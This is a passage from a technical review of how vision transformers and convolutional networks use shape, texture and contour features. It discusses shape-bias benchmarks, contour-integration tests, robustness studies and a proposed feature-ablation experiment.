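Large transformers are closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these scores:

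| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 0.96 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.91 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, images slightly blurred | 0.96 |

The last three rows come from one network with the same weights, so any contour features it has were present when it scored 0.60. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves coarse outlines, which shifts the network's answers towards shape. The score therefore depends on how easy each cue is to read in the test images, and a low score doesn't mean that a model lacks contour features.

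Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur roughly matches what the human visual system picks up from a picture shown for 200 milliseconds, as in the human version of the test. If they are right, part of the gap between people and models comes from the input. Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, so the same effect could explain its score of 0.99.

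### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. Suppose a model classifies 1,280 images, with 400 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 680 others. Its shape bias is 400/600, or 67%, although it gave the shape answer for only 31% of the images and most of its answers match neither cue. A model with 800 shape answers, 400 texture answers and 80 others has the same score. The ratio also rises when a model gets worse at recognising texture. If the first model's texture answers fall from 200 to 100 and its shape answers stay at 400, its shape bias rises to 80%.

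Models give many answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When any ImageNet label counted as an answer, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. When only a preselected set of classes counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the preselected set, so restricting the labels more than doubles the score. For example, if a model's first choice is "rabbit", which is not in the preselected set, its second choice of "cat" can count as a shape answer.

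The cue-conflict images also have problems. Style transfer defines shape and texture through the internal features of another network, and the results don't always match what people see. In a picture with the shape of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the classes in cue-conflict images, their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

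Kim and colleagues compared how well models recognised each class by its shape in the cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it from edge drawings and from silhouettes. Recognition by shape correlated mainly with recognition from edge drawings, and not with recognition from silhouettes. A model can therefore have a high shape bias because it recognises local pieces of contour, such as the point of an ear, without using the whole outline.

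Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on versions of the images with plain backgrounds, and shape bias rose substantially in most models. They take this as a sign that the measure is confounded, since the shapes had not changed. But the original images have similar texture on both sides of the outline, so a plain background also makes the outline much easier to detect. Some of the rise could come from models that use the outline when they can detect it.

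Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They score each image by the rank of the correct label among all the model's labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/rank

If the correct labels rank first, second and fourth in three images, the sensitivity is the mean of the reciprocal ranks, (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. Because shape and texture are scored separately, a model can score high or low on both. Three OpenCLIP and three DINOv2 transformers all showed a statistically significant preference for shape, but only one of the OpenCLIP models did so on the cue-conflict images.

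REFINED-BIAS uses different classes to test shape and texture, so an apparent preference for shape could mean that shape classes such as hourglass are easier to recognise than texture classes such as strawberry. It also never presents conflicting shape and texture cues in the same image. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave higher shape scores to models trained in ways they expected to encourage the use of shape, which makes it less convincing as a test of those expectations.

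Cue-conflict tests have also produced contradictory results on whether preferring shape helps recognition. When Kim and colleagues varied the training of one convolutional architecture, networks with a stronger texture preference were more accurate on ImageNet, but when they kept the training fixed and varied the architecture, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate. In REFINED-BIAS, accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture, which suggests that more accurate classifiers use more of the available cues.

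### Removing one cue at a time

A model may label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" because the skin fills the whole picture, yet still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur has been smoothed away. The first result shows the model's preference when shape and texture conflict, and the second shows how much it relies on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measures reliance by suppressing one kind of information and recording how much accuracy remains.

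They chose 50 images for each of 16 classes and made four altered versions of each image. To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces were about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

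Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of each image, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of class names. In the original cue-conflict experiment, people had clicked on icons that showed the silhouette of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape. The table shows how much of the accuracy on unaltered images remained, in percent:

| Viewer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
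|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues reject the claim of an inherent texture bias. In their tests, ResNet-50 with basic training kept almost 80% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed, but less than 28% after the finer shuffle, so they conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training considerably reduced this reliance without a change of architecture.

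The finer shuffle impaired the standard ViT about as much as the ResNet-50 with modern training, which is evidence against the idea that attention alone makes a network use shape. The CLIP transformer's results were closest to people's in all four conditions. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages more human-like use of features, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions.

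The coarser shuffle is the best test of whether recognition depends on whole outlines. Cutting a cat into nine pieces and mixing them destroys its outline, yet the transformers in the table kept at least 92% of their accuracy, and people kept 96.5%. An intact outline is therefore not necessary for recognising these images. It could still matter for harder ones, because the researchers mostly picked images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and many of these probably contain several cues that are each enough for recognition.

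The ViT's fall from about 93% to 64% between the two shuffles suggests that it uses structures that survive in a 75-pixel piece but not in a 37-pixel piece. These could be stretches of contour, such as a complete ear, or arrangements of parts, such as an eye above a nose, since shuffling breaks up both.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the finer shuffle left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. Since the filter removed only about half of the texture, a small drop doesn't prove that texture matters little.

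The shuffled images kept all of their fine texture, so a network that depended mainly on texture should still have recognised them. The basic ResNet-50 did not, which is a better argument against texture bias. But shuffling also adds straight seams between the pieces, and these could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing shape. Some modern training recipes also hide or mix parts of images, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces in particular.

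Reliance on texture also varies with the task. Suppressing texture reduced performance much more in ResNet-50 networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial images than in networks trained on everyday photographs. This makes sense because a ploughed field, for example, has a recognisable surface but no characteristic outline.

### The same pieces, two animals

Visual anagrams avoid the problem of balancing shape against texture. Doshi and colleagues made pairs of images by rearranging the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both images have the same fur-like brushwork and colours, so a model has to use the arrangement of the pieces to tell them apart.

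The pairs were made with an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, the researchers computed a correction for each arrangement, rearranged the second to match the first, and added the two. This yielded 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs (1.2%). A model that ignored the arrangement would give both images the same answer and score zero.

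| Model | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 B/14 | Self-distillation | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised, convolutional | 16.7% |
| BagNets | Supervised, convolutional, very local | 1.4–5.5% |

The SigLIP model and the supervised ViT are the same size and have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 75.0% and 76.4%, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the large difference in how they use arrangement. With only 72 pairs, a score of 61% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences among the best models mean little, but the gap between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT is far too large to be chance. The researchers also had to get answers from the models in different ways, such as text prompts for SigLIP and a trained classifier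 for DINOv2.

Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a model could in principle use these to classify the anagrams. BagNets are a control for this because their units respond to patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, enough to cover a short stretch of seam. They classify ImageNet photographs with 41% to 61% accuracy but were near chance on the anagrams. This rules out solutions that use only very small patterns at the seams, but larger patterns where two pieces join could still help other models.

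Across the 86 models, the anagram score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. But networks trained on images with randomised textures had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones and did hardly any better on the anagrams. The same was true of networks trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) and of networks that pass on only their strongest activations. Doshi and colleagues conclude that a model can come to prefer shape over texture without getting better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

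A high anagram score doesn't establish that a model uses contours. A wolf and an elephant differ in outline, but also in where their eyes, legs and ears are. A model with no representation of the outline could still tell them apart by the arrangement of these parts.

### Limiting how far attention reaches

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, one layer at a time. They let each patch attend only to patches within a distance of one or two, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, or only to patches farther away. They left the class token's attention unrestricted. In DINOv2, restricting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced the anagram score and changed the class token, most of all in the middle layers. Blocking attention to nearby patches had almost no effect. The supervised ViT, which does poorly on the anagrams, depended less on distant patches.

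This is causal evidence that DINOv2 needs attention beyond the immediate neighbourhood to solve the anagrams. However, only 13 of DINOv2's 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so keeping only the nearby patches removes about 95% of them, while keeping only the distant ones removes about 5%. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches scattered over the whole image would show whether the distance of the patches or their number matters.

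The mask also blocks some attention inside a single piece, because each piece is about four and a half patches wide. Some of the damage could therefore occur because tokens can no longer combine information across their own piece, regardless of how the pieces are arranged.

A comparison of activations supports the idea that arrangement becomes important around the middle of the network. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images made from the same pieces had similar activations, whichever animal they showed. Just past the midpoint, activations for images of the same animal became more similar, and by the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces remained the main influence on similarity through the last layers.

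*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes what might set DINOv2 apart from a supervised ViT. In DINOv2, the tokens keep the two-dimensional layout of the patch grid through all layers while their content changes steadily. A model needs both layout and content to know which part is where, but comparing the two networks can't show that this combination causes DINOv2's better performance.

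### Outlines in fragments

People can recognise a frying pan from a few short strokes along its outline. Psychologists call this contour integration, the joining of separate edge fragments into one contour. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 models. Of the tests covered here, this one is the most closely connected to contours.

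The researchers extracted the contours from photographs of 48 objects in 12 categories, including bananas, boots and sewing machines, and replaced them with fragments. They used nine fragment densities, from 12% to 100% of the greatest number that fits without overlap. One group of 25 people saw segments, which are short lines that follow the direction of the contour. The other group saw phosphenes, which are round dots that mark the contour's position but not its direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

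The researchers tested models in two ways. In the zero-shot test, they used the existing ImageNet classifiers of 621 models and mapped the labels to the 12 categories. In the other test, they trained a new linear classifier on each model's penultimate layer, using 120 other fragmented images at the same density. This classifier is a probe that predicts object categories instead of borders.

Most models, like people, did very well on the original photographs and the unbroken contour images, but the models fell behind people when the contours were broken into fragments. People were still right half the time with 35% of the fragments. According to the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results, doubling the number of fragments added about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for the models with new classifiers and 3 for the zero-shot models. At the highest density, the fitted accuracies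 were about 83%, 44% and 15%, respectively.

The gap between 44% and 15% suggests that the models' activations contain information about fragmented objects that their own classifiers don't use. But part of the gap may be because the new classifiers had only 12 categories to choose from and were trained on similar images.

Vision transformers as a group did no better than other architectures. Across all conditions, including the intact photographs, 257 vision transformers with new classifiers averaged 34% accuracy. The best of them averaged 54%, compared with 59% for people. A 2024 version of GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, came close to human accuracy without additional training.

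### Does direction reveal integration?

Accuracy was higher with segments than with dots, by 1.96 standard deviations for people, 1.55 for models with new classifiers and 0.84 for zero-shot models. This is the expected result if people join fragments into a line, because segments that point along the line would help them do so. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the integration bias. A model that is right on 60% of the segment images and 50% of the dot images has an integration bias of 10 points.

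The test doesn't quite establish that the model connects segments to their neighbours, as the name implies, because each segment's direction is informative on its own. A truck's outline has mostly horizontal and vertical segments, while a bowl's has segments in many directions, so counting directions might be enough to tell them apart. A good control, which the researchers don't report, would be to rotate each segment by 90 degrees, so that the directions remain just as informative but the segments no longer line up.

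Across the 1,038 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.814) and less strongly with the amount of computation per image (0.334). Architecture mattered less than either. Integration bias also grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.594). Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that models learn contour integration from data and don't need special connections for it.

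The result makes it plausible that scale helps, but the training sets differ in more than size. The largest ones come from the web and probably include drawings, logos and diagrams, which could teach a model to recognise sparse outlines. Integration bias is also related to overall accuracy partly because of how it is measured, since a model at chance on both segments and dots must have a bias of about zero.

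To go beyond correlations, the researchers trained several small convolutional networks (ResNet-18) on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. The networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. They also developed a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on images with randomised textures. That ResNet-50 had barely half the integration bias of people.

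In control experiments, adding unbroken contour images to the training had little or no effect on shape bias, so the increase didn't come merely from seeing pictures without texture. Training with dots alone also raised the shape bias above that of the texture-randomised network. The benefit seems to come from having to recognise objects whose outlines have gaps, even when the fragments don't show the contour's direction. Whether the same training would have this effect on a vision transformer is an open question.

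### From scores back to features

These scores describe only a network's inputs and outputs. Connecting them with contour features requires changing something inside the network and measuring recognition again. Doshi and colleagues came closest to this by masking attention in DINOv2. They showed that recognising rearranged objects depends on attention beyond the nearest patches, but their masks block all information carried over that distance, including colour, texture and position as well as contours.

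Experiments that target contours more precisely have measured other outcomes. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* intervenes on BEiT and measures how it fills in a notch, while Tartaglini and Lepori's ablations and the texture swaps in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) test what a probe can decode. Lonnqvist and colleagues did change shape bias, but through the training images, and they didn't identify which features changed.

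A researcher could combine two existing experiments by neutralising a transformer's continuity heads and then giving it the fragmented objects. If the heads help it to recognise objects by their contours, accuracy should fall more for segments than for dots, for example from 50% to 38% for segments and from 40% to 37% for dots. Removing random heads from the same layers should not produce this pattern. In a similar test on DINOv2, the researcher could delete the border concepts from the output tokens and count shape and texture answers separately. Neither Tartaglini and Lepori nor Fel and colleagues report such a test.

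## Contour features and robustness

Many researchers want models to use outlines because they hope such models will be more robust, meaning that they stay accurate when images change. The changes they have in mind fall into four groups, which affect outlines differently:

| Change | Example | Effect on the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | A grainy or unfocused photograph of a cat | Noise adds false edges, and blur softens real ones |
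| New style or texture | A painting of the cat in blue brushstrokes | Mostly survives |
| Adversarial perturbation | Tiny pixel changes, computed to make the model answer "dog" | Looks the same to people |
| Misleading background | A cat basket without a cat | The basket has an outline of its own |

Contour features should make a model more robust because many image changes destroy texture but preserve outlines. If a change removes the texture of a cat's fur, a model that relies on the outline should still recognise the cat, while one that relies on the fur should fail.

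This is most convincing for changes of style and also applies to blur, but not obviously to noise. The earlier edge filter, which subtracts the right half of a 16 by 16 patch from the left half, gives 128 for an edge with brightness 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A second filter, with columns of weights alternating between 1 and −1, also gives 128 for fine stripes of brightness 1 and 0. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel gives the output of both filters a standard deviation of 16 × 0.5 = 8, so the edge and the stripes are still equally easy to detect. Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, a slight blur, lowers the response to the edge only to 120, but turns the stripes an even grey and lowers the response to them to 0.

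The argument is weaker still for the other two groups. An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can target any feature the model uses, including contour features. A model that treats a basket as evidence of a cat may well recognise the basket by its shape.

### Training on stylised images

The early support came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, the preprint of the 2019 study that introduced the cue-conflict test. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs included the right label in its top five predictions for 92.9% of photographs, but for only 16.4% of the repainted images.

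Training on the repainted images raised the network's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also coped better than the ordinary one with almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had seen none of them in training. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to representing objects by shape. The one exception was blur, which harmed the new network more than the ordinary one. This result fits their explanation poorly, because blur should favour outlines. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings may have filled the training images with too much fine detail.

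Stylised training makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to much more varied images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects using a smaller convolutional network and 20 ImageNet classes. They converted the photographs into black-and-white edge maps, trained a network on those, and then continued training on edge maps and photographs together. For comparison, they trained another network on stylised images in the same two stages.

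| Training images | Shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images | Accuracy after shuffling 16 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 63 | 67.2% |
| Stylised images, then photographs too | 144 | 38.5% |
| Edge maps, then photographs too | 155 | 34.1% |

All the networks recognised the images before they were shuffled, so a lower score on the shuffled versions means that a network depends more on how the pieces fit together. By both measures, the edge-map network used shape the most. However, stylised training consistently helped with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and edge-map training did not.

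Mummadi and colleagues found that training networks on edge maps in painted styles produced the strongest shape bias. Overlaying the original photographs on these edge maps restored the texture, which produced the best robustness but greatly reduced the shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles made the networks robust and that shape bias was a by-product.

Their experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that more shape bias always makes a network more robust to corruption. It is weaker evidence about contours, because a network trained on clean edge maps might learn to detect thin, sharp lines instead of whole outlines, and noise and blur both disturb such lines.

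A network may already have robust features without using them much. One study started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylised or corrupted images to adjust only the scale and offset in its normalisation layers. This considerably increased shape bias or robustness. Finding contour features in a transformer may therefore be weak evidence of how robust it is.

### Comparing models on shape and texture alone

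In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues compared 43 image classifiers and 23 segmentation models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They made two versions of each test image without using a neural network. For the shape version, a diffusion process spread colour along edges but hardly across them, which smoothed surfaces and kept strong outlines. For the texture version, they divided the image into irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image.

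They combined a model's accuracy on the two versions into a robustness estimate:

R = (accuracy on shape version + accuracy on texture version) / (2 × accuracy on original)

For a supervised ViT with 16-pixel patches, this gives (0.699 + 0.931) / (2 × 0.994) ≈ 0.82. A second score, the decomposed shape bias, is the shape version's share of the sum of the two accuracies, after each is divided by its average over all models.

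The researchers then measured how much accuracy each model kept under noise, blur, contrast changes and two other distortions. The table shows how well each score predicted the models' ranking, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For segmentation, "accuracy" means the overlap between predicted and true regions. The ranges cover different numbers of cells. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes.

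| Predictor | Classification | Segmentation, Cityscapes | Segmentation, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict shape bias | 0.793 | – | – |
| Accuracy on shape version | 0.887 | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Accuracy on texture version | – | 0.196–0.529 | 0.235–0.355 |
| Decomposed shape bias | 0.707 | 0.672–0.809 | 0.404–0.751 |
| R, both cues combined | 0.951 | 0.466–0.570 | 0.381–0.570 |

The most robust classifiers were those that could use either cue on its own. Shape bias predicted robustness less reliably. The CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches had a cue-conflict shape bias of 0.56 and kept 69.6% accuracy under the distortions, while ConvNeXt L, a convolutional network, had a shape bias of only 0.35 but kept 78.4%.

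In segmentation, performance without texture mattered much more than performance without shape. This makes sense, since segmentation partly involves drawing borders, and it fits the high ranking of border concepts in DINOv2's segmentation head. But results on Cityscapes suggest that sharp outlines are not the reason. High-pass filtering removes broad areas of light and dark and leaves mainly fine edges, so models that rely on those edges should perform well on filtered images. On Cityscapes, performance without texture had almost no correlation with robustness to this filter (−0.133). On ADE20K the correlation was moderate (0.421).

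These are correlations across trained models, and better models tend to do better on every test. On ADE20K, accuracy on unaltered images alone predicted robustness at 0.719. Smoothing surfaces to make the shape version also removes fine detail, as the blur distortion does, so part of the agreement comes from the similarity between the tests.

### Gains in one kind of robustness, losses in another

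A more direct method is to train networks to use edges and test them on several kinds of change. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this by distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher. Their main teacher learned from event-camera data, which record changes of brightness and so emphasise edges. Another teacher learned from ordinary edge maps of ImageNet photographs. All the students in the table are the same convolutional network and receive ordinary photographs:

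| Student's training | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy after colour shifts | Points lost to fine-grained noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 61.8% | 29.6 |
| Teacher trained on edge maps | 27.9% | 66.1% | 35.5 |
| Teacher trained on event data | 28.1% | 65.4% | 12.2 |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 21.3% | 50.6% | 1.5 |

The edge-map student became better at recognising sketches and worse at coping with noise. Adversarial training improved robustness to noise but made sketch recognition worse. It also gave the greatest resistance to adversarial attacks, so a network can resist these attacks without being good at recognising sketches.

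Kihara and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and found smaller benefits in the largest ones, so their results don't apply directly to transformers. The results do show that improving a network's recognition from edges can make it less robust in another respect.

Training that improves robustness to blur can also reduce robustness to noise. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. Average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8% under blur and fell from 51.5% to 49.6% under noise. They didn't measure shape bias, so the link to shape in their title remains a hypothesis.

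### When edges outlast texture

An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image as little as possible while making the model change its answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse, a large change after which the model keeps its correct answer:

distance(x, x′) ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the correct label and ε the minimum distance. The procedure adjusts the pixels to keep the model confident in y, and moves x′ away from x whenever the distance between them falls below ε. Borji used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. At large distances the images became coloured noise, but the convolutional network under attack still labelled them all correctly.

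The attack damaged texture faster than edges. At ε = 5, a measure of texture similarity had fallen to 0.00, while the overlap between the edges of the original and altered images was still 0.45, falling to 0.31 at ε = 16. Borji therefore predicted that a supposedly shape-biased vision transformer would recognise the altered images better than a second convolutional network.

To test this, he calculated the share of its normal accuracy that each network retained. For example, the second convolutional network's accuracy fell from 93% on the original images to 48.5% at ε = 16, so its retention was 0.485/0.93 ≈ 0.52. The transformer's retention was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the convolutional network's at every ε from 2.5 upwards, which contradicts the prediction.

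But the surviving edges may have been of little use to anyone. The overlap score combines how many original edges remain with how many new ones have appeared:

F1 = 2 × kept / (2 × kept + new + lost)

Suppose an attack leaves 60 of an image's 100 edge pixels and adds 200 false ones. The score is then 120 / (120 + 200 + 40) ≈ 0.33, close to the value at ε = 16, although most edges in the altered image are false. The accuracy of a network that Borji had trained on edge maps fell from 60% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of five people in a pilot test fell from 85% to 8%, with wide margins of error. People rely heavily on shape, so the transformer may also have failed because the outlines were no longer recognisable.

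The transformer is also unrepresentative of the other models in this field. It has 1.8 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10. The prediction relied on earlier findings of shape bias in other transformers. The result also does not concern ordinary adversarial robustness. An adversarially trained network kept 45% accuracy under an ordinary attack, but the reversed attack succeeded against it every time.

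### Removing misleading features from a classifier

All of these studies compare whole models or change how a model learns, so they can't isolate the effect of its contour features. Editing features inside a trained model can isolate that effect. The Yonsei team's *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* edits features in the supervised ViT to counter misleading background cues.

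They took seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to such cues. Many photographs of freight cars, for instance, contain graffiti, so a model can come to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each class, choose one image that contains the misleading cue.
2. Build a small circuit for that image, with the three most important SAE features in each layer.
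3. Inspect the features and pick out the misleading one by hand.
4. Ablate that feature and test the model again.

In the freight-car circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9 fed a freight-car feature in layer 10. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and left the other two in place.

The main measure was the probability that a random image of the class scores higher for that class than a random image containing only the misleading cue. A model does badly on this measure if it often gives images of graffiti alone a high freight-car score. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class, served as an upper bound.

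| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Separation of class from misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The edits achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, using a single image per class. This is good evidence that the method can find features that the class scores depend on. The comparison doesn't include ablations of random features from the same layer, although removing one at random seems unlikely to improve the separation this much.

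The small change in overall accuracy could hide much larger losses in individual classes. Seven classes make up 0.7% of the ImageNet validation images, so losing 10 percentage points in each would lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 points. Measuring accuracy separately for these seven classes would show whether the model still recognises freight cars without graffiti.

None of the edited features was a contour feature. They represented bird feeders (for the hummingbird class), graffiti (freight cars), eucalyptus (koalas), water jets (fireboats), labels (hard discs), houses or a river (gondolas), and tennis courts or players (rackets). The tennis court feature may respond partly to painted lines, but the researchers interpreted it as a scene. The edits make the model more robust by stopping it from using particular objects and settings in its decisions, but they don't test whether it then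 relies more on outlines.

Features in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) are similar, representing blond hair, land and water backgrounds, and images with writing on them.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of work from 2025 onwards found no study that weakens or strengthens line, curve or border features in a vision transformer and then measures robustness. Studies of how adversarially trained models work internally, such as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), may contain relevant ablations.

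The supervised ViT from the Yonsei study would be a practical choice because its line and curve features are already labelled. The experiment should edit whole families of features in layers 1 to 3, not just the published examples L1#299, L2#579 and L3#801, because neighbouring curve features could otherwise carry much of the same information. The experimenter should first use drawings of straight strokes to confirm that the curve features respond to curvature. One condition would set the features to their median values on every patch and add back the SAE's reconstruction error. A second would multiply their activations by 1.5.

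Any damage to a network is likely to reduce accuracy more on difficult images than on easy ones, so the effect of editing contour features needs to be compared with the effect of editing other features. Suitable controls would be 100 random groups of features from the same layers, each with the same number of features as the contour group, similar activation frequency and strength, and a similar effect on accuracy for ordinary photographs. Editing a group of texture features matched in the same way would show whether any effect is specific to contours.

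*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a check that blurs the image patch where a feature is active and, as a control, a random patch elsewhere. Blurring a patch adds fewer artificial edges than blanking it would.

Each kind of robustness needs its own test:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| Noise and blur | ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, with separate scores for noise and blur |
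| New style or texture | Stylised ImageNet images and sketches |
| Adversarial perturbation | Small attacks, computed afresh for each edited model |
| Misleading background | Images with only the misleading cue, as in the freight-car test |

The attacks have to be recomputed for each edited model. An attack computed for the original model might fail on an edited one simply because the two differ, which would look like a gain in robustness.

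For the first two tests, the experimenter could use only images that the original model recognises both before and after the change. The quantity of interest is the extra damage on changed images, compared with the controls:

effect = (drop on changed − drop on ordinary) for contour features − the same difference for controls

Suppose that removing the contour features lowers accuracy from 100% to 96% on ordinary images and to 80% on blurred ones, while removing random control groups of features lowers it to an average of 96% and 93%. The extra loss under blur is then (20 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 13 percentage points greater for the contour features than for the controls. If the contour features' extra loss was larger than that of at least 95 of the 100 control groups, and strengthening the same features improved accuracy under blur, this would be strong evidence that they help the model withstand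 blur.

An effect near zero would count against the claim, but only if the edit removed the contour information. Researchers could check this by using a probe on a later layer to predict the direction of drawn outlines. If the probe still succeeded, the model would have kept the information by another route, and the experiment would be inconclusive.

If contour features respond to the false edges that noise creates, removing them might improve accuracy on noisy images but reduce it on blurred ones. Running the same tests on DINOv2 would require border features from its earlier layers, because deleting the border concepts from its output tokens would test only the classifier that takes those tokens as input.
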